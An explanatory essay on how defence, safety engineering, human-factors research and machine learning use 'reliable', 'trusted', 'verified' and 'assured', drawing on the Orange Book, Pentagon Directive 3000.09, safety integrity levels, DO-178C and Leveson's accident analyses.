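# What trust, assurance and reliability mean in defence, engineering, human-factors research and machine learning

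## The basic distinctions: reliability, safety, trust and assurance

Reliability, safety, trust and assurance all concern whether a machine will do what people need of it, and how anyone can know. Defence officials write these terms into requirements and contracts. Safety engineers use them in the analyses that come before a licence or certificate. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use them in experiments on operators, and machine-learning engineers use them in reports on how well a model performed. The terms' meanings only partly overlap across the four fields, and people from all four fields work on the same documents when a military system has a machine-learning component.

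A drone programme's progress report might contain the sentence "the target classifier is reliable, verified and trusted". The classifier is the software that labels objects in the drone's camera footage, such as a truck, a tank or a bus.

A procurement officer would probably take the sentence to mean that the unit runs for the contracted number of hours between breakdowns, the contractor has shown compliance with each requirement, and the component comes from an approved supplier.

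A safety engineer would conclude much less from it. To her, reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions, so a claim of reliability means little until the time and conditions are given. She would take "verified" to mean that the classifier matches its specification. She could not tell from the sentence whether anyone would be hurt if the classifier behaved exactly as specified.

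The human-factors researcher would ask who trusts the system, because he would take "trusted" to describe the operators' attitude. High trust might worry him if the operators were just as confident in fog as in sunshine.

To the machine-learning engineer, "reliable" most likely means high test accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly. "Verified" means that somebody reran the evaluation and got the same number. "Trusted" is vaguer and may refer to the group of properties that the field calls trustworthy AI. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports in its *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* that roughly 14 percent of AI papers use at least one of 13 keywords for these properties. Reliability and robustness are the most frequent, which CSET attributes partly to the fact that they are metrics any evaluation is expected to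 report.

Adding a number would not help much. Suppose the report had called the classifier "98 percent reliable". The procurement officer could fairly take this to mean a 98 percent chance of completing a ten-hour sortie without a breakdown. If breakdowns occur at a constant rate, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean time between failures, so an *m* of 500 hours would give about that figure. The machine-learning engineer would take it to mean 98 correct labels in every 100 test images. A classifier with that accuracy, shown 1,000 objects in a sortie, would mislabel about 20 even if conditions matched the test exactly, and it could do so without breaking down.

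### Faults, failures and harm

Computer scientists who work on dependability distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, such as a design mistake. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and an error can disappear before it reaches anyone, for instance when the program overwrites the bad value.

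Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight, in June 1996. The rocket carried guidance software from its predecessor, Ariane 4, including a function that Ariane 5 did not need. About 30 seconds after liftoff, an unexpected input value raised an exception in that function. The main guidance computer shut down, as its designers had intended in such a case, and so did the backup, which had received the same value. The rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup computer protects against well, but a backup doesn't help when both computers have the same design fault.

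Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a system can cause accidents even when none of its parts fail, contrary to what engineers have often assumed. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A fail-safe system may break down often without hurting anyone, because it is designed to fail into a harmless state. Improving either reliability or safety can also worsen the other. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. The most effective protections against accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon also make it less likely to detonate when ordered.

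If the imagined drone's classifier cannot identify objects in haze and sends the aircraft home, it is unreliable but, in most settings, safe. If its specification instead allows only two labels, "truck" and "tank", and requires it to choose the closer one, it will label every bus a truck. It is then reliable, because it meets its specification, but not necessarily safe.

Leveson's best-known example of harm without failure is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, and sensors of this type give a brief false signal when the legs unfold. Engineers knew about this signal, but the software requirements did not describe it and the software designers made no allowance for it. The most likely explanation for the crash is that the software registered the false signal as a touchdown, then shut down the engines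 when it began using the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres. The lander would then have hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

Leveson concludes that the lander's legs and software both performed reliably and that no component failed. But her own paper on spacecraft accidents also records a general requirement that the flight software protect against premature touchdown signals, and the software did not meet it. The software also failed by the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, who count a service as failed if it breaks its specification or if it follows a specification that misdescribes what the system is for. Whichever standard is used, more durable sensors would not have saved the lander. Safety depends on how the parts act together in their setting. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that an engineer can judge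 a valve's reliability by examining it, but cannot learn from the valve alone whether the plant is safe.

### Verification and validation

The gap in the lander's requirements also illustrates the difference between verification and validation. According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification shows by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that the product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the product achieves its purpose in the environment where people will use it. Engineers validate the product against the concept of operations, which describes how users will work with the system, and test it under realistic conditions with typical users.

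Verification is only as good as the requirements. Testers who checked the lander's software against requirements that left out the false signal would have had no requirement against which to catch the problem. In the drone programme, a requirement might read "the classifier shall label at least 95 percent of daylight test images correctly". The contractor can verify that in an afternoon, but if the crews then fly mostly at dusk, the verified classifier is of doubtful use to them, and only validation would have revealed this.

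Avižienis and colleagues use "validation" only for checking the specification, while NASA uses it for checking the product in use. The wider sense, covering both checks, is more useful for the cases that follow, because a sound specification can still lead to a product that its users cannot work with.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. An operator who trusts an image classifier expects its labels to be right, and one who relies on it accepts them without checking the images. The two usually go together, but *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for people who test military AI, describes how people can rely on a machine for reasons other than trust. Too much explanation from a machine can overload operators until they accept its output because they have no capacity left to question it. The guide also cites experiments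 suggesting that people under stress will follow a robot into danger even when they do not trust it. A questionnaire about trust would miss this kind of reliance, and a log of operators' actions would record it but not the reason for it.

Avižienis and colleagues define trust differently, as "accepted dependence", and the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling, as when there is no alternative. By their definition, the less one system does to tolerate another's failures, the more it trusts that system. A drone that acts on the classifier's label with no second check therefore trusts the classifier completely, even though neither has attitudes. The overloaded operator also trusts the machine in this sense, but may not trust it in the psychological sense. Computer-security specialists use the word in much the same way as engineers when they call a component trusted, meaning that its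 failure could break the security policy.

So the question "is it trusted?" can have one correct answer based on an operator survey and a different one based on a wiring diagram. Razin and Alexander report more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology in the academic literature. Their own definition combines both senses. They call trust a cognitive state, but one in which the trusted party gets power over some of a person's goals, and handing over that power is much like reliance.

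Trustworthiness is a property of the system: the qualities that would justify trust, whether or not anyone feels it. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) gives the example of American Airlines returning the Boeing 737 Max to service. The airline publicised that the first flight carried its president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may well have raised public trust, but it was irrelevant to regulators and did not change how trustworthy the aircraft was. Human-factors researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

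### Tate on assurance

David Tate wrote the paper for the Pentagon's research and engineering office while working at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres. It is mostly an argument about language. Tate complains that officials and executives talk about trust in AI as if it were one thing.

Tate first sets three conditions for trustworthiness. When people use the system correctly, it must dependably do its job well and dependably do nothing undesirable. The people who are meant to work with it must also dependably use it correctly. This last condition rules out a self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then needs decisive action at once, because people are bad at that kind of monitoring. Tate also cites software for reading mammograms, which helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice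 it raised costs without improving detection, apparently because the doctors had behaved differently when they knew they were in a study.

This last condition means that people's trust in a machine partly determines whether the system is trustworthy, because their trust affects how they use the machine. Tate does not dwell on this consequence. If two squadrons received identical drones, the drones would be less trustworthy in the squadron whose crews had stopped checking the labels. The distinction between trustworthiness as a property of the machine and trust as a person's attitude is clear for a bridge, but less so for a machine that works with people as a team.

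Assurance adds the judgement of whoever authorises a system's use. Tate defines a system as assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. How much confidence is enough depends on the risks and benefits, and some industries set the requirement through graded assurance levels. A change of mission or authority can therefore leave a system unassured even if the system itself hasn't changed. Official definitions of assurance differ. JFAC, a US defence body for software and hardware assurance, defines it as confidence. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, defines it as what provides "a compelling case" for trustworthiness. Confidence and the case for it are easy to confuse, but an official can have either without the other.

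Tate then asks whose trust a programme needs. Different groups need different things, and one test report will not provide them all. In a 2020 report, Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz wrote that testing should build trust with the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to give it a task. Tate answers that the commander needs assurance, while the operator needs to rely on the system in the right situations, which takes training, familiarity and a good interface as well as test data. Congress wants grounds for spending the money, and the public wants to believe that the system serves national security within ethical limits.

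Tate concludes from this that designers cannot "build in" trust. A watchmaker working alone can build accuracy into a watch, but no known method lets a developer build the right kind of trust into a system, because that takes trial and error with the people concerned, and different people need different evidence. Tate's main example of the mistake is an engineering scheme called the "Trust V". Its description explains that the aim is systems worthy of trust, but then returns to the language of building trust in. Transparency does not solve the problem either, since an explanation that helps an operator will not generally satisfy a regulator.

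As stated, Tate's claim is a little too strong, because designers evidently can produce trust. Razin and Alexander describe technology companies that use trust research to hold their users' attention, and cite work in which the appearance of transparency reassured people whether or not the transparency was real. Tate is still right that designers cannot guarantee, during design, that people's trust will match how trustworthy the machine is. Tate proposes dropping the general word "trust" and stating, for each audience, which claim needs support, by what argument and evidence, and at what level of confidence. The format for this is the assurance case, of which the safety case is one type.

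### Four questions for each case

Tate's evidence consists largely of things people wrote. The paper does not trace any accident or failed programme to the word "trust", so it leaves open how much harm loose usage does. The Mars Polar Lander is a warning against assuming the worst. Everyone on the project could have agreed on the meaning of "verified", and the line about the false signal would still have been missing. The official investigation, as Leveson reports, pointed to cost and schedule pressure and to the corners that people cut under it. To tell a failure of vocabulary from a failure that merely has a misused word somewhere in its paperwork, one has to ask of each case:

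1. Who used the word, and in what sense?
2. Who read it, and in what sense?
3. Which requirement or decision rested on it?
4. Would an agreed definition have changed the outcome?

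## How defence programmes use trusted, reliable and assured

A commander has to decide whether to depend on a new system using evidence that is never complete, and someone has to answer for the decision. While a test engineer can simply report a failure rate, defence officials need a word for the point at which the evidence is good enough to act on, for a particular use and on a particular person's authority. This need is the best argument for the way they use words like "trusted" and "assured". Tate's definition of assurance, which rests on the authorising official's confidence, fits it closely. "Trusted", the oldest of the defence terms, originally had a different meaning.

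### The Orange Book

"Trusted" became an official US defence term in August 1983, when the Pentagon's Computer Security Center published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, commonly called the Orange Book after its cover. The Department of Defense (1985) later made a revised edition mandatory for its own security evaluations. The criteria dealt with a problem with time-sharing, in which many people used one large computer at once but only some of them were cleared for its most secret files.

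Early shared computers did little to protect users from one another. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Marvin Schaefer, who later became the Center's chief scientist and helped write the Orange Book, recalls working on one at a research company in the 1960s. He and some colleagues grew tired of waiting for room to load their programs, so they wrote a small program that took over the operating system and moved other users' work out of the way, sometimes crashing the machine.

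In 1972 a study panel for the US Air Force proposed a remedy called the reference monitor, a single mechanism that stands between programs and files. When a program asks to open a file on a user's behalf, the mechanism compares the user's clearance with the file's label and allows or refuses the request. The panel set three conditions: nobody can tamper with the mechanism, every request goes through it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without the last condition, nobody could know whether the other two held. Engineers called a working version a security kernel. Many researchers claimed that secrets would be safe even if an enemy wrote the rest of the operating system, as long as the right people wrote the kernel.

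That claim was too strong, because two programs can pass information without opening the same file. Suppose a hostile program can read top-secret data. The kernel stops it from copying the data into a file with a lower label, but the program can fill the disk one second and free it the next. A second program, with a lower clearance, checks each second whether the disk is full and so reads the message one bit at a time. Specialists call this a covert channel. Some parts of an operating system make such channels hard to avoid. For example, the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, works efficiently only if it has information about programs at every level of secrecy. A hostile program could use the scheduler's decisions as a signal even if the scheduler worked as specified, and researchers had no direct way to verify that it leaked nothing.

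According to Schaefer, difficulties like these led the specialists to call such systems "trusted" instead of "secure". They also replaced "security kernel" with "trusted computing base", which covers all the security-relevant parts of a system, including those, like the scheduler, that they could not fully check. "Trusted" was a more modest term, meaning that the security policy depended on these parts, whether or not they deserved to be trusted.

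Calling part of a system trusted in this sense means only that the security policy depends on it, so good designers try to make as little of the system trusted as they can. The Department of Defense notes that most components in the highest-rated products can be "completely untrusted" because the policy does not depend on them. By contrast, every part of an old operating system with no internal barriers is trusted.

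The Orange Book also uses "trusted" to mean trustworthy. One of its stated purposes is to give users a yardstick for how much trust they can place in a system. Vendors could advertise their place on the official list of trusted products, and few customers would have read "trusted" there as a statement about dependence. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1990) similarly calls a system trusted if users can trust it to meet their security needs. He adds that a system must be trusted *for* something, which could equally be controlling a shuttle launch or finding court opinions, and that security specialists had tried to take over the word for their own concerns.

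### What buyers made of the ratings

The Orange Book sorts systems into seven classes.

| Class | Name | What it adds, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing: the system failed to meet any higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can restrict access to their own files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | A log traces actions to individual users |
| B1 | Labelled security protection | Secrecy labels, with rules that users cannot override |
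| B2 | Structured protection | Those rules cover the whole system, and designers address covert channels |
| B3 | Security domains | The trusted computing base meets the reference monitor's conditions |
| A1 | Verified design | Designers prove that the design satisfies a formal model of the policy |

Some of the requirements concern features, such as keeping a log, and others concern assurance, meaning the grounds for believing that the features work. Those grounds are mostly tests in the lower classes, but in the higher classes they come increasingly from the structure of the design and rigorous analysis of it. An A1 system does much the same things as a B3 system, but there is better reason to believe that it does them. Even in A1, the proof covers the design and not the program code. An early draft included a class A2 for verified code, but this was dropped in January 1983 because it was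 beyond the state of the art.

The Department of Defense explains that a product evaluation leaves out the setting in which people will use the product, so a rating did not authorise its use. Before a system could handle classified information, it also needed certification for its particular use and then accreditation, a formal approval by an official who remained responsible for the system's security. A product could therefore be called "trusted" without accreditation, which marked the decision to depend on it.

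Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria ranks its classes on a single scale to suit purchasing officers. A rival proposal from MITRE, a nonprofit research company, would have let developers choose the requirements that suited each application. Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, objected that purchasing officers know how to specify a purchase but not how to compare competing technical ideas. The document follows his view, and its labels are modelled on bond ratings.

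Many buyers then asked for the top grade. Schaefer recalls a large number of contracts that specified A1, and at least one that specified the abandoned A2 so that the system would not become obsolete. In many of these cases B1 would have been enough, because everyone on the system would have had clearance for nearly everything on it. A1's extra assurance helps against break-ins but has no effect on leaks between users at the same level of secrecy. Asking for a lower grade also caused trouble. One purchasing officer refused to allow an Air Force requirement for B2 because only one product had that rating, which made the requirement look anticompetitive.

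Clearer definitions would probably not have stopped the overbuying. The Orange Book set out what A1 required, and the Center published a method for choosing the class a site needed. But according to Schaefer, the customers wanted the best system money could buy.

Definitions mattered more in the evaluations. When evaluators asked what a phrase meant, its authors often disagreed. Rulings on disputed wording took weeks, months or even years, and some vendors abandoned their products because the hardware had become obsolete by then. Schaefer calls the neglected glossary a significant cause of these delays. Other causes included a shortage of experienced evaluators and rulings that tended to add new requirements.

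A single grade could also hide a product's strengths. KVM/370, a system that had been named as a model for A1, met that class's requirements for security architecture and formal proof. It would still have received a D because its kernel could not detect how individual users shared files inside one virtual machine. A buyer who saw only the grade would have ranked it with systems that had hardly any protection.

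### Sufficient confidence in autonomous weapons

The Orange Book states its policy as rules about labels and clearances, but nobody has comparably exact rules for a weapon that chooses its own targets. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons, in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's guidelines were meant to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The version reissued in January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that one purpose of the update was a common understanding of the directive, and that the directive does not prohibit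 any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive requires verification, validation and realistic testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will meet three requirements. It must work as expected against an enemy who adapts. It must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. It must also be robust enough to minimise failures, including those caused by jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield.

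The directive gives no number for "sufficient". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the rigour of testing must match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. The directive is more specific about who decides whether confidence is sufficient. Unless a weapon falls under an exemption, such as the one for supervised defences against incoming attacks, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff takes part both times. If later changes to the algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures take the weapon outside that approval, it needs a new review.

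Defence programmes use these terms best when named officials accept a weapon for a stated use based on evidence, and must reassess it if the use changes. A failure rate alone would not show who accepted the weapon, for what use, on what evidence, or when they must reassess it.

The directive also uses "verify" in a way that could easily mislead an engineer. Before development begins, the senior officials must "verify" that plans for testing are in place. They are checking only the plans, so a weapon could pass its first official verification before any engineer had tested a finished example.

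The Department of Defense also defines "minimise" in the directive's glossary. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never firing. This is sensible, but anyone who skips the glossary will think the directive requires a lower risk than it does. The glossary also counts a "perceived" loss of function as a failure, and includes human error and enemy action among the causes. A reliability engineer who counted only breakdowns under stated conditions would record far fewer failures.

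Officials sometimes describe the directive loosely. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 news report, quotes a defence official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That seems to allow a commander to choose the area and time and then let the weapon pick its targets, as the definition of an autonomous weapon describes. Members of the public would more likely take "in the loop" to mean that a person approves each shot.

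Outsiders cannot easily learn what has counted as sufficient in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

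### Reliable and dependable AI

The directive also applies five ethical principles for AI that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "reliable", AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department will test and assure their safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout their life cycles.

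This overlaps with the engineering definition because a well-defined use specifies some of the conditions under which a system should work. If a drone programme had defined its classifier's use as daylight only, crews flying at dusk would know that the test results did not cover them. But the principle contains no probability or period of time, and it includes safety and security, which engineers treat separately. Read literally, it commits the department to testing an AI system but sets no standard of performance, so a classifier that performed badly in every test would still have been "subject to testing". Elsewhere, the directive lists "reliability" beside effectiveness and suitability as something for testers to assess, so there it must be a narrower quality. A contractor who promised "reliable AI" under the directive could therefore mean either this narrower quality or the broader principle.

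Britain's Ministry of Defence prefers "dependable", which appears in the title of its AI directive, JSP 936. The word has an advantage over "trusted" because it describes only the system, not its users' feelings.

Dstl warns in its guide that assurance does not guarantee trustworthiness, complete safety or anything else. It advises people who assemble an assurance case to look for evidence against the system too, and suggests that if they find none, they have probably not looked hard enough. It also advises them to consider how widely and for how long people will use the system, because a failure rate that is tolerable for a few drones on a short trial might not be tolerable for thousands over several years.

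Dstl also explains why such a case is harder to make for AI. In a traditional system, engineers break a clear goal into precise requirements, test each one and combine the results. An AI system often starts from a vague goal, and its training data supply some of the requirements by example, so the separate pieces of evidence are harder to combine. Evidence also goes out of date quickly, because a test mostly gives confidence in one combination of algorithm, data and hardware. Engineers have to test again when any of these changes.

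### Trust as a means to faster adoption

The Pentagon turned its ethical principles into a programme called Responsible AI. A memorandum in May 2021 set out six tenets for it, including "warfighter trust", and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in October 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* describes Responsible AI as the department's approach to ensuring that AI is safe and trustworthy, with the goal of speeding adoption. According to the 2022 plan, trust speeds adoption by helping to overcome uncertainty and hesitancy. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division was tasked with accelerating adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and with streamlining policy barriers.

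There is nothing wrong with this when the system is good. Soldiers who refuse a sound tool lose its benefits, and Dstl likewise counts using a system too late as a drawback. But if the division found that a classifier failed at dusk, calibrated trust would require crews to use it less, and the division's good assurance work would set back its own goal of faster adoption. The officials do say that trust should come from rigorous assessment, and GAO's recommendations deal with staffing and the forum for settling Responsible AI issues, not with misuse of the word "trust". Still, a programme that judges itself by adoption has a reason to welcome rising trust without checking whether the system's performance justifies it.

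The meaning of "responsible" has also changed. The 2020 principles emphasised judgment, care and the avoidance of bias. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 kept the term, but GAO reports that Responsible AI now involves using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon is rushing to field AI faster than it can evaluate it. The January strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release, and it created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. In May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of these models on its most highly classified networks to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not expand its evaluation facilities, workforce or legal capacity to match. General-purpose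 models also change constantly, so a single test before deployment soon loses its value.

They argue that the 30-day rule defeats its own purpose, because operators will learn not to trust a model if nobody has worked out how it fails, and will bypass it in the field. They also warn that operators may defer too readily to a machine that produces articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. Both could happen, to different crews or at different times, but their opening example suggests that too much reliance is the more immediate risk. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Those operators were not bypassing the machine, but evaluation, rather than the pace of use, is needed to establish whether they had good grounds for relying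 on it.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon seems not to have publicly announced a new text by early December.

The dispute is partly about definitions. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a surveillance drone that only labels vehicles, even if someone else fires on the basis of the label. CSIS discusses treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a more limited update.

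Senator Ruben Gallego is more worried about a hurried revision, and in a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a new version cut short testing, verification and validation, or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. The department is meanwhile setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

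## How safety engineers use reliability, integrity and assurance

Directive 3000.09 requires the rigour of a weapon's testing to match the harm an unintended engagement could do, but it provides no scale for either. Safety engineers in the chemical, rail, car and aircraft industries have used such scales for decades. Their standards tie the rigour of the work to the harm a failure could do, and their safety claims apply to a whole system in a stated setting.

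*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. No system is perfectly safe. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that system's context, so an aircraft that is safe enough for an air force may not be safe enough for an airline.

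This approach has a good record. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers contributed to this record, as did the standards. Tying a claim to a setting also helps people notice when the claim stops applying. If a plant switches to a more volatile chemical, its engineers know they have to redo the safety analysis.

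### From a hazard to a requirement

A hypothetical chemical plant uses a catalyst to drive a reaction and cooling water to carry off the heat. Its engineers begin by looking for hazards, which are states of the plant that could lead to harm. One hazard is that the reactor overheats and releases toxic gas. They trace its possible causes, such as a failed pump or a stuck valve, and estimate that the plant will lose its cooling about once every ten years.

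An alarm warns the operators, who should be able to restore the cooling by hand nine times out of ten. That leaves one overheating every 100 years. Suppose the company and its regulator will tolerate one release every 20,000 years. The engineers need to reduce the risk by a further factor of 200, so they add an automatic shutdown, which may fail at most once in every 200 times that the plant needs it:

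1/10 per year × 1/10 × 1/200 = 1/20,000 per year

The engineers can now write the requirement: when the reactor reaches 150°C, the shutdown shall close the catalyst valve and fully open the cooling valve within ten seconds, and its average probability of failing to do so shall be no more than 0.005.

Multiplying the failure probabilities works only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm and the shutdown read the same temperature sensor, one bad sensor disables both. The figure for the operators is also a guess about people who may be dealing with several alarms at once. Still, another engineer can see each assumption and challenge it, which would be much harder if the requirement just asked for a "reliable shutdown".

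### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts targets for safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Integrity is close to reliability, but it concerns only the safety function. A shutdown system that often stops the plant for no reason is unreliable in the everyday sense and expensive to own, but it can still have high integrity because the levels are based only on dangerous failures.

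| Level | Function needed at most once a year: probability of dangerous failure each time | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The imaginary plant's shutdown, at 0.005 failures per demand, falls in SIL 2. A failure figure needs its unit before it can be assigned a level. For a function that the plant rarely needs, 10⁻⁵ failures per demand is the strictest limit of the most demanding level, but for one that runs continuously, 10⁻⁵ failures per hour is the loosest limit of the least demanding level.

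A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from the sensor through the computer to the valve. When a supplier advertises a "SIL 3 sensor", this means only that the sensor is suitable for use in a SIL 3 function. A sensor, computer and valve that are each suitable would still not make a SIL 3 function if they were badly connected.

Engineers can estimate failure rates for hardware because parts wear out at fairly predictable rates. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes. For software, IEC 61508 therefore mainly recommends development and checking techniques, more strongly at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A supplier who calls a program "SIL 3" is making a claim about how they developed it.

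### Software levels in aviation

The same distinction is more explicit in aviation. Regulators accept DO-178C, a document from the US standards body RTCA, as a way to show that civil aircraft software is fit for certification. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft, which determines the software's level. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

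| Level | Hazard class | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or a slightly heavier workload | 26 |
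| E | No safety effect | None that matters for safety | 0 |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but it also requires much more thorough testing and far more checks by someone other than the author. Suppose one line of code deploys the thrust reversers if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level C the tests must run every statement in the program, and a single test with both conditions true could cover this line. At level A the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least three tests.

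DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety analysts cannot use it as they would use a failure rate for hardware. Outsiders often mistakenly take "level A" to mean that the software fails no more than once in a billion hours. The mistake is easy to make because regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be about that rare, but that target applies to the failure condition in the aircraft, and engineers usually meet it by combining several safeguards.

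If two computers run the same program, the same input can stop both, as happened on Ariane 5. An analyst who ignored the warning might overlook this and give two level A computers a joint failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody could check the billion-hour figure by testing, since a billion hours is over 100,000 years.

A level records how much care the developers took. More care very probably means fewer mistakes, and certified aircraft software has a good service record, but the standard does not specify how many fewer mistakes level A software will contain than level C software. The level is also unsound if the judgement of severity behind it is unsound. For example, Boeing rated the unintended operation of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic.

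### Leveson's chemical reactor

SILs and software levels are both based on what happens if something fails. Leveson argues that this leaves out a large class of accidents, because reliability and safety are different properties. One example in *Engineering a Safer World* is a real accident at a chemical reactor.

A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to a reactor. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave everything it controlled as it was and sound an alarm. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held its valves steady, as specified. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated, and its contents were discharged into the atmosphere through the relief valve.

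Every part did what its specification required, including the relief valve, whose job was to stop the vessel from bursting. A more reliable computer or level A software would have carried out the same instruction. The reactor is therefore a clearer example than the Mars Polar Lander, whose software broke a general requirement.

The standards require a hazard analysis, which should have caught the bad instruction. But an analyst who goes through the parts asking how each might fail will miss this accident, because no part failed. Leveson proposes going through the control actions instead and asking when each would be dangerous. Holding the cooling valve steady is usually harmless, but it is dangerous just after the computer adds catalyst. An analyst who noticed this would write a different instruction.

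The automatic shutdown in the imaginary plant would probably have helped too, because it responds to the temperature whatever the cause. Engineers get the most from the standards when they specify safety functions against the hazard itself rather than a list of expected breakdowns. The people involved with the real reactor needed to ask what the plant would be doing when the computer froze its valves, and agreeing on a definition of "reliable" would not have saved the reactor.

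### Components that learn from data

In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, so if a cooling valve opens at the wrong temperature, someone can find the code responsible. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. The National Academies describe the training examples as the component's specification. This specification is always incomplete, and the network can learn the wrong pattern from it. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was using snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

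Many of the usual checks also lose their value. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of the car industry's safety standard which found that about 40 percent of its software safety methods do not apply to machine-learning models. Coverage testing, for example, is less useful because a single photograph can exercise nearly all of the code that runs a neural network. A tester can reach full statement coverage and learn almost nothing about how the network treats the next photograph.

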